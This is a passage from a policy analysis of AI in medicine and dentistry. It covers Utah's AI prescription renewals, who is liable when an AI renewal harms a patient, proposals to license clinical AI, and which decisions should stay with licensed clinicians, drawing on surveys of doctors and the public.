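Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, told AP that the opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Some of it may, but doctors' motives have no bearing on Smith's observation that a patient's health has often changed after six months. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that once regulators have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly without facing the same scrutiny again, a concern that has little to do with doctors' incomes. Pavelle already hopes to add injections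 for diabetes and weight loss to Doctronic's list, and Oskowitz would like the AI to order tests and interpret the results.

So far the evidence favours going ahead with the first phase, in which physicians approve every renewal, and not rushing to end it. Patients gain convenience at little extra risk, and the state gets data it could not get otherwise. The case for letting the AI act alone is much stronger for some drugs than for others. A patient whose antihistamine is wrongly renewed will probably be fine, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. Suddenly running out of a blood thinner can also kill, because the patient may have a stroke.

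People without a regular doctor have the most to gain, but they also have the least complete medical records, and nobody else is likely to notice if their treatment no longer suits them. Utah could allow them an immediate 30-day renewal and make any longer supply depend on the free telehealth visit that its AI office has so far only recommended.

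## Who answers for harm, and proposals to license AI

A patient injured by an AI system can't sue the software, so a person or a company has to answer for the harm. Suppose a man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and his family doctor's practice uses AI to handle renewals. Last week his lips swelled for several hours. Lisinopril can cause such swelling, and a patient who has had it should stop the drug, because the next episode may affect his tongue or throat and block his airway. The AI recommends another 90-day supply, and a doctor approves it with one click. Three weeks later his tongue swells, and he spends four days in intensive care.

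He could bring claims against the doctor, the practice and the company that developed the AI. The strength of those claims depends on whether the chatbot asked about his lips and, if he told it about them, whether the doctor's summary included that information.

### The claim against the doctor

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed him a duty, that she fell below the standard of care, and that her failure caused his injury. He normally needs another doctor to testify about what a careful doctor would have done.

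If the summary mentioned the swelling, his claim is strong, because any family doctor should know this side effect. The 119 other renewals in her queue don't excuse her. In Texas, a practitioner must personally review all AI-generated recommendations before making a clinical decision, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*. If she had approved his renewal there without reading it, her breach of that rule would help his case.

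If the summary left out the swelling, the patient would have to show that a careful doctor would have read the whole conversation or telephoned him. Many doctors would do neither for a routine renewal. If the practice checks only a sample of renewals, perhaps no doctor opened his file, and he may struggle to show that any individual was careless. The defence could also dispute the cause, for example by blaming a food allergy.

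Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that the standard of care may change as more doctors use AI. A doctor could then face claims both for following bad advice from AI and for ignoring good advice.

### The claim against the practice

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work. If the doctor is an employee and the man wins against her, he can usually recover damages from the practice too, without showing that the practice itself was at fault.

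Software is not an employee, so if no person was careless in handling the patient's prescription renewal, he would probably have to prove that the practice was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the AI. He might show that the practice gave doctors ten seconds to review each renewal, or that it ignored an earlier complaint about missing symptoms.

The practice could reply that it bought a popular product and followed the instructions. There is little settled law on what else a reasonable practice should do. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on using AI responsibly. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* calls their collaboration a new standard of care, but courts have not yet settled whether it is. An office with ten staff could also argue that it can't test software as a hospital does.

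A product's popularity is poor evidence that it is safe. Derek Angus, who co-wrote a 2025 report on medical AI, said that the most widely adopted tools had been evaluated the least, according to Medical Brief. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital program that missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it.

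Some states are moving more responsibility to the organisations that use AI. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that California's hospitals and clinics, not only developers, will be responsible for how AI behaves in patient care. A New York bill, SB 7263, would let people sue the "proprietor" of a chatbot that gives advice only a licensed professional may give. Yolin (2026) writes in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that a proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying technology. A practice that put such a chatbot on its website could therefore be liable under the bill even if the maker of the language model was not.

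### The claim against the developer

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. The man would have to prove that the AI is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused his injury. To prove that the design was defective, he would usually have to identify a practical, safer design. Here that is easy, because the developer could have added a fixed rule that refers patients to a doctor if they take lisinopril and report a swollen face. He could also claim that the developer knew the AI's summaries sometimes omitted symptoms and failed to warn the practice.

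The claim could fail for several reasons. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, in which case he would have to prove negligence. The developer could blame the doctor who approved the renewal. It could also argue that it had to warn doctors, not patients, and did so in its manual. A language model may give a different answer when his lawyers repeat the conversation. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* argues that courts can't determine the cause of an injury unless someone can reconstruct which version of the model ran and what it produced.

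A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the first point by treating AI systems as products and creating a federal claim against their developers. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive already explicitly counts software as a product, and member states had to apply it by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The liability of doctors and hospitals is still largely left to national law and is often unclear. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the European region had liability standards for errors by AI in healthcare.

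Even if the man wins all three claims, he may not be fully compensated. Suppose a jury awards him $500,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the doctor, 10% to the practice and 40% to the developer, which is bankrupt and uninsured. In states where each party pays only its own share, he collects $300,000. In states that make the remaining parties cover the shortfall, he collects the full $500,000, and the doctor and practice pay the developer's $200,000 share even though they couldn't change the design.

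### Money, discipline and an explanation

An insurer can pay for the man's hospital stay and lost wages whether a person or an AI made the mistake. A state could even set up a fund to pay patients injured by AI, regardless of who was at fault.

Compensating one patient doesn't protect the next one who takes lisinopril and has swollen lips. A medical board can summon the doctor, ask what she read before signing off, and order training or suspend her, but it can't do this to software. A regulator with the right powers could question the developer's engineers and suspend the company's permission to operate, but most medical boards were set up to discipline individuals.

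The man may also want to know why it happened. A doctor can tell him, though she may not remember it well and her lawyer may advise her to say little. A language model will give a reason if asked, but that reason may not match how it reached its recommendation. The more reliable explanation would come from the stored conversation, the summary and how long the doctor spent on the screen.

### Whether companies are easier to hold to account

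One objection to requiring a licensed person to answer for every decision is that companies can be held to account more effectively. A developer usually has more money than a doctor. It can correct every copy of its software overnight, whereas disciplining one doctor teaches the others little. Its logs can show whether the same mistake has harmed other patients. The threat to a doctor's career is also weaker than it sounds, because a board would rarely revoke a licence over one careless prescription renewal.

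This is a good argument for making developers liable for design errors, which recur until somebody fixes them. But companies can avoid accountability in ways that people can't. A company can go bankrupt before a court decides the case against it, and its founders can start another. A regulator may also hesitate to suspend a company that renews prescriptions for 100,000 patients, since all of them would need another prescriber at once.

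A doctor can also refuse if the practice's owner tells her to approve 120 renewals unread. Her own licence gives her a reason to say no, and the owner can't easily overrule her. Suing the company afterwards doesn't replace that protection. But the protection works only if she has the time and information to judge the cases, and many doctors fear they will have neither.

### The doctor who only signs

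Doctors worry that practices and developers will keep the savings from AI while the clinician who signs the prescription takes the blame. In the AMA's 2026 survey, physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory changes that would build their trust in AI.

*The Clinician's Veto*, the survey of prescribers by LaRocco and colleagues, also asked who should answer for harm. It described four cases in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the agent acted without involving the clinician. In the other two, it passed the case to the clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. In each pair, the agent was highly confident in one case but not in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

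On average, respondents held the organisations more responsible than the individuals in all four cases. The gap was least clear when an unsure agent had passed the case on. When the agent had acted alone, respondents blamed its developer more (by 0.29 points) if the agent had been confident than if it had been unsure. They held patients least responsible in every case, even though the patients had consented to the use of AI.

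These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the average for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, whose very low scores pull it down. LaRocco and colleagues note in a caption that organisations did not score higher than individuals when the agent had passed the case on, so respondents may have held the clinician about as responsible as the organisations in those cases. The respondents were also clinicians judging clinicians, and a court might divide the responsibility differently.

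The survey also didn't test a situation like the doctor's in the lisinopril case. In every survey case that reached a clinician, the clinician had made a decision and written down the reasons. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge not knowing whether clinicians would accept the same responsibility if they had less time than they wanted. The written comments suggest they wouldn't. Liability was the main concern, and one respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

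Support for autonomous prescribing was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It reached 23.5% only for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the level of uncertainty at which an agent must pass a case to a clinician.

The AMA's position has become more protective of doctors. At an earlier AMA panel, a speaker named Curtis said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" (Medical Economics, *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*). On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a brief that divides responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, summarises the brief: developers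 answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can "meaningfully exercise".

In the lisinopril case, this would put most of the blame on the developer if the summary omitted the swelling. If the summary mentioned it but the practice allowed doctors only ten seconds per renewal, the practice would bear a large share. The principle is sensible, but it protects employed doctors more than owners, because in a small practice the doctor who approves the renewal may also be the owner who set the ten-second limit.

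NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on AI liability on 9 November. The AMA will seek legal protection for physicians who decide against using an AI tool or who reject its advice. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, rather than the physician, to be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. The policy commits the AMA to lobby for these laws but doesn't change anyone's liability by itself.

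It is debatable how far the law should protect doctors who reject AI advice. Suppose the AI had warned the doctor to stop lisinopril and she had renewed it anyway. A law that shielded her completely would leave the man worse off because she had ignored a correct warning. A narrower law could establish that disagreeing with AI is not negligence in itself, but still require her to meet the standard of care. That would protect a doctor who had a good reason to disagree.

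The rule on defective products also has a gap, because a product can be defective and a doctor careless in the same case. If the AI recommended the renewal despite the swelling, but its summary clearly mentioned the swelling, the defect and the doctor's carelessness both contributed to the injury. Dividing the fault, as the AMA's October brief suggests, seems fairer than excusing the doctor altogether.

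### Four ways to license AI

Doctors, a think tank and a member of Congress have each proposed ways to authorise AI to do clinical work. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argued in 2025 that regulators should license generative AI much as they license clinicians. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the idea in JAMA in April 2026 and added details, which Bergman explains in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the university. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would license a company as a new type of healthcare provider.

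The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026 would authorise an AI system to perform a particular function. The framework uses the word "licensure", but Nonalgorithmic quotes a footnote saying this is "not licensure to practice medicine". The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), introduced by Representative David Schweikert, would let AI qualify as a prescribing practitioner under federal drug law.

| Proposal | Test of competence | Who decides | Who is liable | Status in late 2026 |
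|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged licence (Bressman, Bergman and others) | Medical exams, then supervised work in a clinic | A federal office | The institution using the AI carries "real responsibility"; other shares not specified | Proposal in medical journals |
| Cicero Institute's model act | Safety and performance at least as good as a careful clinician's | The head of a state licensing agency | The licensed company, with a cap on some damages during its trial period | Bills in Idaho and Iowa failed |
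| AMA framework | Evidence that suits the function and its risks | The practice or health system | Each party, according to its control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm | Published guidance, not binding |
| H.R. 238 | FDA clearance, approval or authorisation | The FDA and the state legislature | Not specified | Introduced in January 2025, not passed |

### What would count as competence

Under Bergman's version, an AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in a clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for a limited set of tasks in that setting. An AI at a rural clinic might be licensed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe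 without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

The exams would probably do little to prevent the lisinopril case. An exam question about a patient with swollen lips would mention the swelling, while the AI at the practice has to ask about it and include it in the summary. The supervised period is a better test, but this reaction affects well under 1% of people who take such drugs, so several hundred renewals might not include one. Testers could have actors report rare warning signs to the AI. In Bergman's example, a rural clinic that has lost all its physicians would also have to find some elsewhere to supervise the AI.

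The Cicero act sets the standard as that of a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same or a similar specialty. The state would publish benchmarks, which might include error rates and results for different groups of patients. A company would normally hold a provisional licence for two years, then get a full one if it met the benchmarks. In the meantime, the state could limit its territory, its number of patients or the conditions it treats.

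Some of these limits have wide exceptions. With a doctor's referral or attestation, the company could exceed its cap to treat any consenting patient who lives in an area short of health professionals or has several chronic conditions. In a state like Utah, where nearly every county has some shortage, the cap might not restrict the company much. If the state did not decide on an application within about 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence by swearing that it met the requirements. That licence would last up to 90 days, so patients could receive AI care before any official had judged whether it was safe.

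Under the AMA's framework, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, clinicians should identify what the AI does and for whom, examine evidence of its safety and benefit, and check more rigorously where a failure would do more harm. The framework has no pass mark, so clinicians then decide what the AI may do and how closely to supervise it, and revise both decisions as evidence comes in. A large hospital could do this evaluation well, but a small practice would mostly have to rely on the vendor's evidence.

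H.R. 238 requires authorisation by both a state and the FDA, although LaRocco and colleagues describe it as accepting either. The FDA requirement could be fairly easy to meet, because clearance may need only a comparison with a similar device already on the market.

### Who would set the limits

The proposals also differ on who should make the decision. Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. States would have to accept its certificates but would still make rules on supervision and on which tasks a certified AI may perform. Bressman would also accept giving the job to the FDA. A national office could afford experts that a small state can't, and a developer wouldn't have to pass fifty different tests. But if the office certified a dangerous system, no state could reject the certificate.

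The Cicero act leaves licensing to the head of a state agency, advised by a nine-member board that the governor appoints and can dismiss. Four members are licensed clinicians, one represents the public, and four have expertise in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety. Any rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do needs six votes, though a rule that gives AI more freedom doesn't. The four experts could therefore block a restriction even if every clinician and the public member supported it. The agency would also have to show that no less restrictive rule would reduce a documented risk.

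Cicero's stated reason is that existing professions might use safety rules to keep out competitors. This concern is reasonable, given how doctors have lobbied for ownership rules that protect their incomes. But the act gives AI companies a similar advantage. Bihorac points out that its cap on damages, voting rule and requirements for insurers serve these companies' economic interests. An earlier Cicero memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI*, lists legal certainty for investors among the benefits.

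The AMA's framework leaves the decision to the practice or health system that uses the AI. That organisation knows its patients, but it also profits from needing fewer staff and needs no outside approval for its choice.

### How each proposal would treat the injured man

The Cicero act would simplify the man's claim. If a licensed company's AI treats him and he reasonably relies on it, he and the company have a provider-patient relationship under the act, with a professional duty and civil liability. He could sue the company much as he would sue a doctor, without having to argue about whether software is a product. The Cicero Institute says consumer apps, by contrast, leave patients with no recourse. That is an exaggeration, because people can already sue chatbot companies, but the act would at least require insurance.

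The amount of insurance matters because one fault in an AI can injure many people. The act's example is coverage of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. If an AI's failure to ask about swelling led to injuries in 40 patients and each was owed $200,000, the company would owe $8 million. But the act tells companies to take the number of patients into account, so a state could demand more coverage. It also requires a bond of at least $50,000, which would add little.

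During the trial period, the state could cap the man's damages for pain and suffering unless the company had been grossly negligent, but the cap would not apply to his medical bills or lost wages. The company must have a licensed physician as medical director to oversee safety, but that role alone would not make her liable for the AI's decisions. This keeps her from being unfairly blamed for thousands of decisions she never saw, but it also means that the only physician the act requires might not answer for any of them. The state could fine the company or revoke its licence, but other licensing boards could not restrict the lawful use of its service.

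The act's rules on records could make it harder to explain how a patient was harmed. A company must keep a copy of each version of its software's logic for two years, but must stay insured for the state's time limit on malpractice claims plus one year. If the time limit on claims is three years, a patient could sue in time and find that the company had deleted the version used to treat him. The record-keeping rule also exempts outside components the company can't inspect, such as general-purpose language models, even though the mistake may well have occurred in one of them.

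The other proposals would change less for him. Bergman says the institution using the AI should have real responsibility for testing it locally and for handling escalations and reports of harm, but doesn't say how a court should divide the damages. The AMA's framework could help a judge decide who was able to prevent the injury, but it isn't binding. H.R. 238 would let the AI qualify as a prescriber but doesn't specify who would pay damages for its prescribing errors.

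### Where the bills stand

No state has adopted the Cicero act. Nonalgorithmic reports that Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and passed neither. Iowa's version, *House Study Bill 766*, would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice" alongside the state's existing health boards. Cicero posted version 2.1 on 25 September, ahead of the 2027 legislative sessions. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, has posted a similar bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a member's draft.

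The AFT, a union whose members include nurses, objects in *Healthcare workers warn* that the Cicero act would let AI replace licensed clinicians in whole or in part. *Resolution 1 (A-26)*, submitted to the AMA in March 2026, asked for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". By November, the AMA had a new policy on the question, which it announced in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The Cicero act doesn't call its companies physicians, so the two sides may argue more about what those companies may do than about their title.

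H.R. 238 will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first. Even if it became law, AI could prescribe only in states whose own statutes authorised it. Utah's waivers might not be enough, because they are temporary agreements not to enforce the state's licensing rules against a company.

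## Which decisions should stay with a licensed person

Most clinical decisions legally belong to licensed people today, but many of the laws date from a time when only people could diagnose or prescribe, so they don't settle who should make those decisions now. A decision might stay with a dentist because software is still bad at it, or because someone has to be accountable for it. The first reason may disappear sooner.

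### What the law reserves now

Several states require licensed clinicians to keep final authority over diagnosis and treatment, according to Mondaq's *The State Of AI Regulation In Healthcare*. An advocacy group cited in KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* counted 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed in 2026. Eight states limited insurers' use of AI to deny or reduce coverage.

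Insurance laws in Iowa and Georgia restrict the use of AI to refuse treatment requests but not to approve them, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Since July 2026, Iowa has let software do the first review of a request, but AI may not be the sole basis for refusing one on grounds of medical necessity. From January 2027, Georgia will require a review involving a clinician before AI can issue a refusal. Insurers save money by refusing requests, so the human check applies to the decisions where a mistake would benefit them financially.

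The Federation of State Medical Boards is also drafting recommendations on AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no supervision. They won't be binding, but KFF notes that boards and legislators could use them to shape policy.

### Reasons that better evidence could remove

The simplest reason to leave a decision to a licensed person is that nobody has shown AI can make it safely. A table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies in which AI matched or beat clinicians on selected reasoning tasks. According to the table, these results don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. This lack of evidence is a strong reason not to let AI treat a new cough on its own, but a weak reason to stop it from adjusting insulin within rules a clinician has approved. The evidence has to be judged separately for each task, and this reason would no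 longer apply to a task once a good enough trial showed that AI could do it safely.

Many people would also reserve any decision that could do serious or permanent harm, though the severity of the harm doesn't by itself favour a human. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person should step in when a decision passes a set threshold, such as a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome. But if dentists missed one mouth cancer in ten and a program missed one in twenty, the seriousness of cancer would be a reason to use the program.

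More serious decisions do require more evidence before AI can make them, because small trials can't rule out rare disasters and reviewing a decision later can't restore an extracted tooth. Software also repeats its mistakes, so a faulty update could misjudge the same kind of tooth in a thousand offices on the same morning, rather than harming one patient as a dentist's misjudgment would. Some harm is hard to notice, such as slow kidney damage from a drug, but regular blood tests can reveal it and would weaken the case for reserving the decision for a licensed person.

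Some work needs a person in the room. Even the JAMA essay that argues for autonomous AI limits its claim to mental tasks, and epocrates notes that physical procedures keep clinicians involved. Better robots could change this if trials showed that they were safe. The person present doesn't always have to be a dentist, since hygienists already give injections. A patient may also want human company when she hears that she has cancer. Accuracy trials couldn't show that she is wrong to want it, though another patient might not care.

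### Reasons that evidence can't remove

Some choices depend on what the patient values. Bisson and colleagues imagine a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment after two rounds of treatment have failed. An AI that recommended palliative care would override the patient's wishes, but giving the aggressive treatment might cause suffering and an earlier death. Their proposed remedy includes a structured record of each patient's beliefs and wishes, which the AI would update as circumstances change.

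This example counts against AI less than it seems to, because a human oncologist would face the same dilemma. The decision belongs to the patient rather than the clinician, because a dental licence certifies knowledge of teeth, not of what a particular person should give up to keep one. She should have help from whoever explains the choice best. Trials could show whether AI or a dentist does this better, but not whether a molar is worth $2,500 to her. Software adds a danger because if a program ranks survival above comfort without patients knowing, it will do so for everyone who uses it, and a second opinion from the same program won't help.

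Making the software more accurate also wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because an accurate program can still serve its owner's aims. Licensing doesn't remove it either, as shown by the dentists in Zurich who recommended unnecessary fillings. A practice usually earns more by treating, the reverse of an insurer's incentive, so a rule modelled on the insurance laws would require an independent clinician to check expensive treatment plans, whether a dentist or an AI proposed them. Paying dentists a salary, or preventing the owner from controlling the software's settings, would address the conflict more directly.

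Finally, someone must be accountable when an AI injures a patient, as even an excellent one eventually will. That could be a company, or it could be a clinician who doesn't approve every case. A physician who writes a standing order for flu vaccinations is responsible for the order even though she doesn't see each patient. She could be responsible for the limits placed on an AI in the same way if she had the power to change them and time to audit the results.

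### The AMA's framework and the case against it

*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, which the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, says the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It says tasks can move to other staff, patients or technology, but five responsibilities remain with physicians: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology, and preparing future physicians.

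The framework doesn't specify which decisions AI may not make, so a practice owner can't use it to find out whether software may renew a prescription for amlodipine. In its agenda for a May workshop, the Digital Medicine Society (2026) promised to set out physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities", but the published text kept "enduring" and dropped "non-delegable". Other medical bodies are more definite. The American College of Physicians says AI "should not replace physician decision-making", as quoted in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* The Texas Medical Association opposes AI as an independent tool for diagnosing or prescribing, according to its *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

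The framework's best argument is that physicians who have lost their own expertise can't set an AI's limits or audit it. That is a good reason for clinicians to keep handling some cases of every kind, but not a reason for them to handle every case.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to the JAMA essay by telling Axios that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. This defends the profession but seems to concede that testing needn't stay with doctors. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Goel (2026), a physician in San Antonio, makes a more specific case against ADVOCATE, a federal programme to build AI agents that would adjust heart patients' medicines. He writes that an agent can't hear the crack in a patient's voice when they say "I'm fine". He may be right, but a doctor who approves the dose on a screen can't hear it either. His point supports giving patients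 time with a clinician, which requiring a doctor's signature wouldn't do.

Opponents reply that reserving decisions for licensed people leads to deaths where clinicians are scarce. In *AI disclosure in healthcare*, Knutsson cites World Economic Forum figures of 4.5 billion people without access to essential care and a possible shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030. Goel himself accepts that the United States has too few cardiologists.

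Suppose 1,000 people in a rural county have high blood pressure and the only doctor has time for 400 of them. She gets it under control in 70% of her patients, and an AI working alone would do so in only 50% of its patients.

| Arrangement | Patients reached | Blood pressure under control |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats patients without AI | 400 | 280 |
| Doctor reviews every AI decision | 667 | 467 |
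| Doctor treats 400, AI treats the rest alone | 1,000 | 580 |

The middle row assumes that review takes 60% as long as a full visit, roughly what Google found with g-AMIE, and that reviewed care works as well as the doctor's own. Under these assumptions, letting an AI that is clearly worse than the doctor treat patients on its own still helps more people than requiring her to approve everything. The table leaves out injuries. If the AI seriously harmed one in 100 of its 600 patients, the county would have to weigh those six injuries against the strokes that the extra treatment prevented.

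The argument for letting AI make decisions without a licensed person is strongest for prescription renewals, dose changes and advice on whether to travel for care. It is much weaker in a town where patients can easily see a doctor. It is also weak for most dental treatment, because an area without a dentist lacks someone to fill teeth, and no software can do that.

Many people also use AI for health without going through a practice. In a poll of 1,007 adults for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 51% said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), about one in five of those who used AI for health gave cost or access as a major reason. If a practice can't offer supervised AI care, some people who would have been its patients will ask an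 unsupervised chatbot.

### What doctors and the public say

Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, published on 29 October 2026, is the most detailed recent survey of the public. In June, Pew asked 3,488 US adults whether they were open to AI doing each of eight tasks on its own, open to it "if a human does a final review", or not open to it at all.

| Task | AI on its own | AI with final human review | Not open to AI |
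|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Taking notes | 13% | 56% | 23% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |

Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* found that most adults say they would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. Only 3% would accept a diagnosis from AI alone, but half would accept AI in some role. The 17% for refills is hard to interpret, since "ordering" a refill could mean sending a request that a doctor has already approved.

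In a West Health and Gallup survey of 5,330 adults, reported in November, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, but only 9% would be comfortable without a doctor's review (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). In Pew's survey, 60% were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because Gallup told respondents that the doctor could step in. The power to override is also a weaker safeguard than a final review, because a doctor may never read the decisions she could overrule.

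*AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*, a Sermo survey of 116 US clinicians, reports that 99% agreed physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. When asked for the single most important safeguard, 53% chose mandatory physician review before anyone acts on a recommendation. Sermo calls the respondents physicians, but they included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It collected the responses within five hours on 30 July 2026. Even with a random sample, the 53% could be off by nine points either way.

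The clinicians were more flexible about particular situations. When Sermo asked whether AI recommendations should ever go directly to patients without review, 42% said review should always come first, 49% would allow skipping it in low-risk or very specific cases, and 9% would allow skipping it in most situations. eMarketer reports that none wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions independently. But nearly a quarter of the prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey supported autonomous refills in simple, low-risk cases. Clinicians asked about "routine decisions" in general may think of riskier cases than these refills.

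Public opinion can settle how a practice should treat people who don't want AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that their provider tell them about its use, and 63% wanted more say. A practice can respect both wishes by telling patients when it uses AI and letting them ask for a person instead.

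Opinions can't establish whether the AI is safe. Pew's respondents split almost evenly on whether AI in medicine would lead to better health (37%) or worse (36%), and few of them could have had the evidence to know. Doctors know more, but they also have income and authority at stake. People can also become less open to AI while the software improves. In the Ohio State poll, the share open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

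The people most likely to lack a doctor may be the least willing to accept AI in place of one, which complicates the argument about access. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 22% of lower-income adults were comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment, compared with 43% of upper-income adults. Some lower-income adults would still prefer AI to no care, but Pew didn't ask them about that.

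### Hard cases

Suppose a woman with $600 in savings has an infected molar. Removing the tooth costs $250, while a root canal and a crown cost $2,500. A root canal with an ordinary filling would cost less than one with a crown, but the tooth would be more likely to crack. An AI could give every patient the same list of options, prices and later problems, which might be fairer than relying on a dentist who guesses what each patient can afford. The dentist has to examine the tooth to see whether it can be saved, because extraction is permanent, but the patient then chooses the treatment. She should see the list before hearing the dentist's recommendation, because the dentist earns far more from the crown.

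AI could take over much of the explaining before a procedure, but a clinician in the room should confirm the patient's consent, especially when the patient is frightened. A man who dreads needles may agree to an extraction just to end the conversation. An AI could explain the procedure in his own language the evening before and answer the same question ten times. But the person about to pull the tooth has to notice that he has gone pale, ask again, and stop if he raises his hand. Pennsylvania already lets qualified practitioners other than the surgeon do the explaining. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a surgeon must personally give a patient the information needed for consent, but the legislature changed the law in 2021.

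Several of these reasons apply to prescribing opioids after surgery. Ibuprofen with acetaminophen controls pain after most extractions at least as well as an opioid does. If a patient calls two nights after having a wisdom tooth removed and asks for oxycodone, he may have an infection or an exposed socket, for which treatment matters more than a stronger painkiller, or he may be misusing the drug. An AI could check the state's record of controlled prescriptions and book him an appointment for the morning. It shouldn't prescribe the opioid, because he has a motive to mislead it and an overdose can kill. It shouldn't make the final decision to refuse either, since that could leave him in severe pain. A clinician should speak to him and decide. Federal law already requires a registered prescriber, but the ethical reasons for involving a clinician would apply even without that rule.

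Child abuse is rare enough in most practices that software looking for it would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose abuse has injured five of every 1,000 children a practice sees, and software that examines photographs and records flags four of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other children, about 50 of its 54 flags will be wrong. Sending every flag to the authorities would expose those 50 or so innocent families to an investigation. A dentist can ask how the injury happened and judge whether the explanation fits the injury.

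A clinician who reviews an AI's flags for suspected child abuse may know the parents or fear losing the whole family as patients, so a second clinician should see any flag she dismisses, along with her reason. Every US state requires dentists and doctors to report a reasonable suspicion of abuse, and that duty would apply even if the AI had flagged nothing.

A dentist should decide when it is safe to stop treating a patient who hasn't paid, preferably a dentist who doesn't own the practice, because the patient owes the owner money. If an owner tells an AI booking agent to refuse appointments to anyone who owes more than $500, it will turn away a patient who is halfway through a root canal, even though nobody decided to dismiss him. A dentist has to finish the treatment or leave the tooth safe, and give him reasonable notice to find someone else. The AI can send payment reminders and offer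 instalments.

In the last case, automating the first response to possible poor treatment would protect patients better than leaving it to a licensed person in the practice. Suppose software reviews old radiographs and finds that 12 of an employed dentist's last 40 root fillings stop too far short of the root tip, compared with four of the owner's 40. The gap is probably too large to be chance alone, but she may treat the most difficult teeth, so the AI shouldn't discipline her on this evidence. The owner shouldn't have sole control of the evidence either, because he profits from her work and could be sued over it. The software should instead send the finding automatically to an outside dentist, who can examine the images and, where necessary, the patients. Patients whose treatment is failing need to be told, whatever the practice would prefer.

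### Sorting one day's decisions

This section uses the same reasons to sort the twenty decisions from the two example offices. It relies on the ethical argument and the evidence in late 2026, not on what each state permits.

| AI may decide | AI may decide within limits set and audited by a clinician | AI proposes and a clinician decides | A clinician decides and acts |
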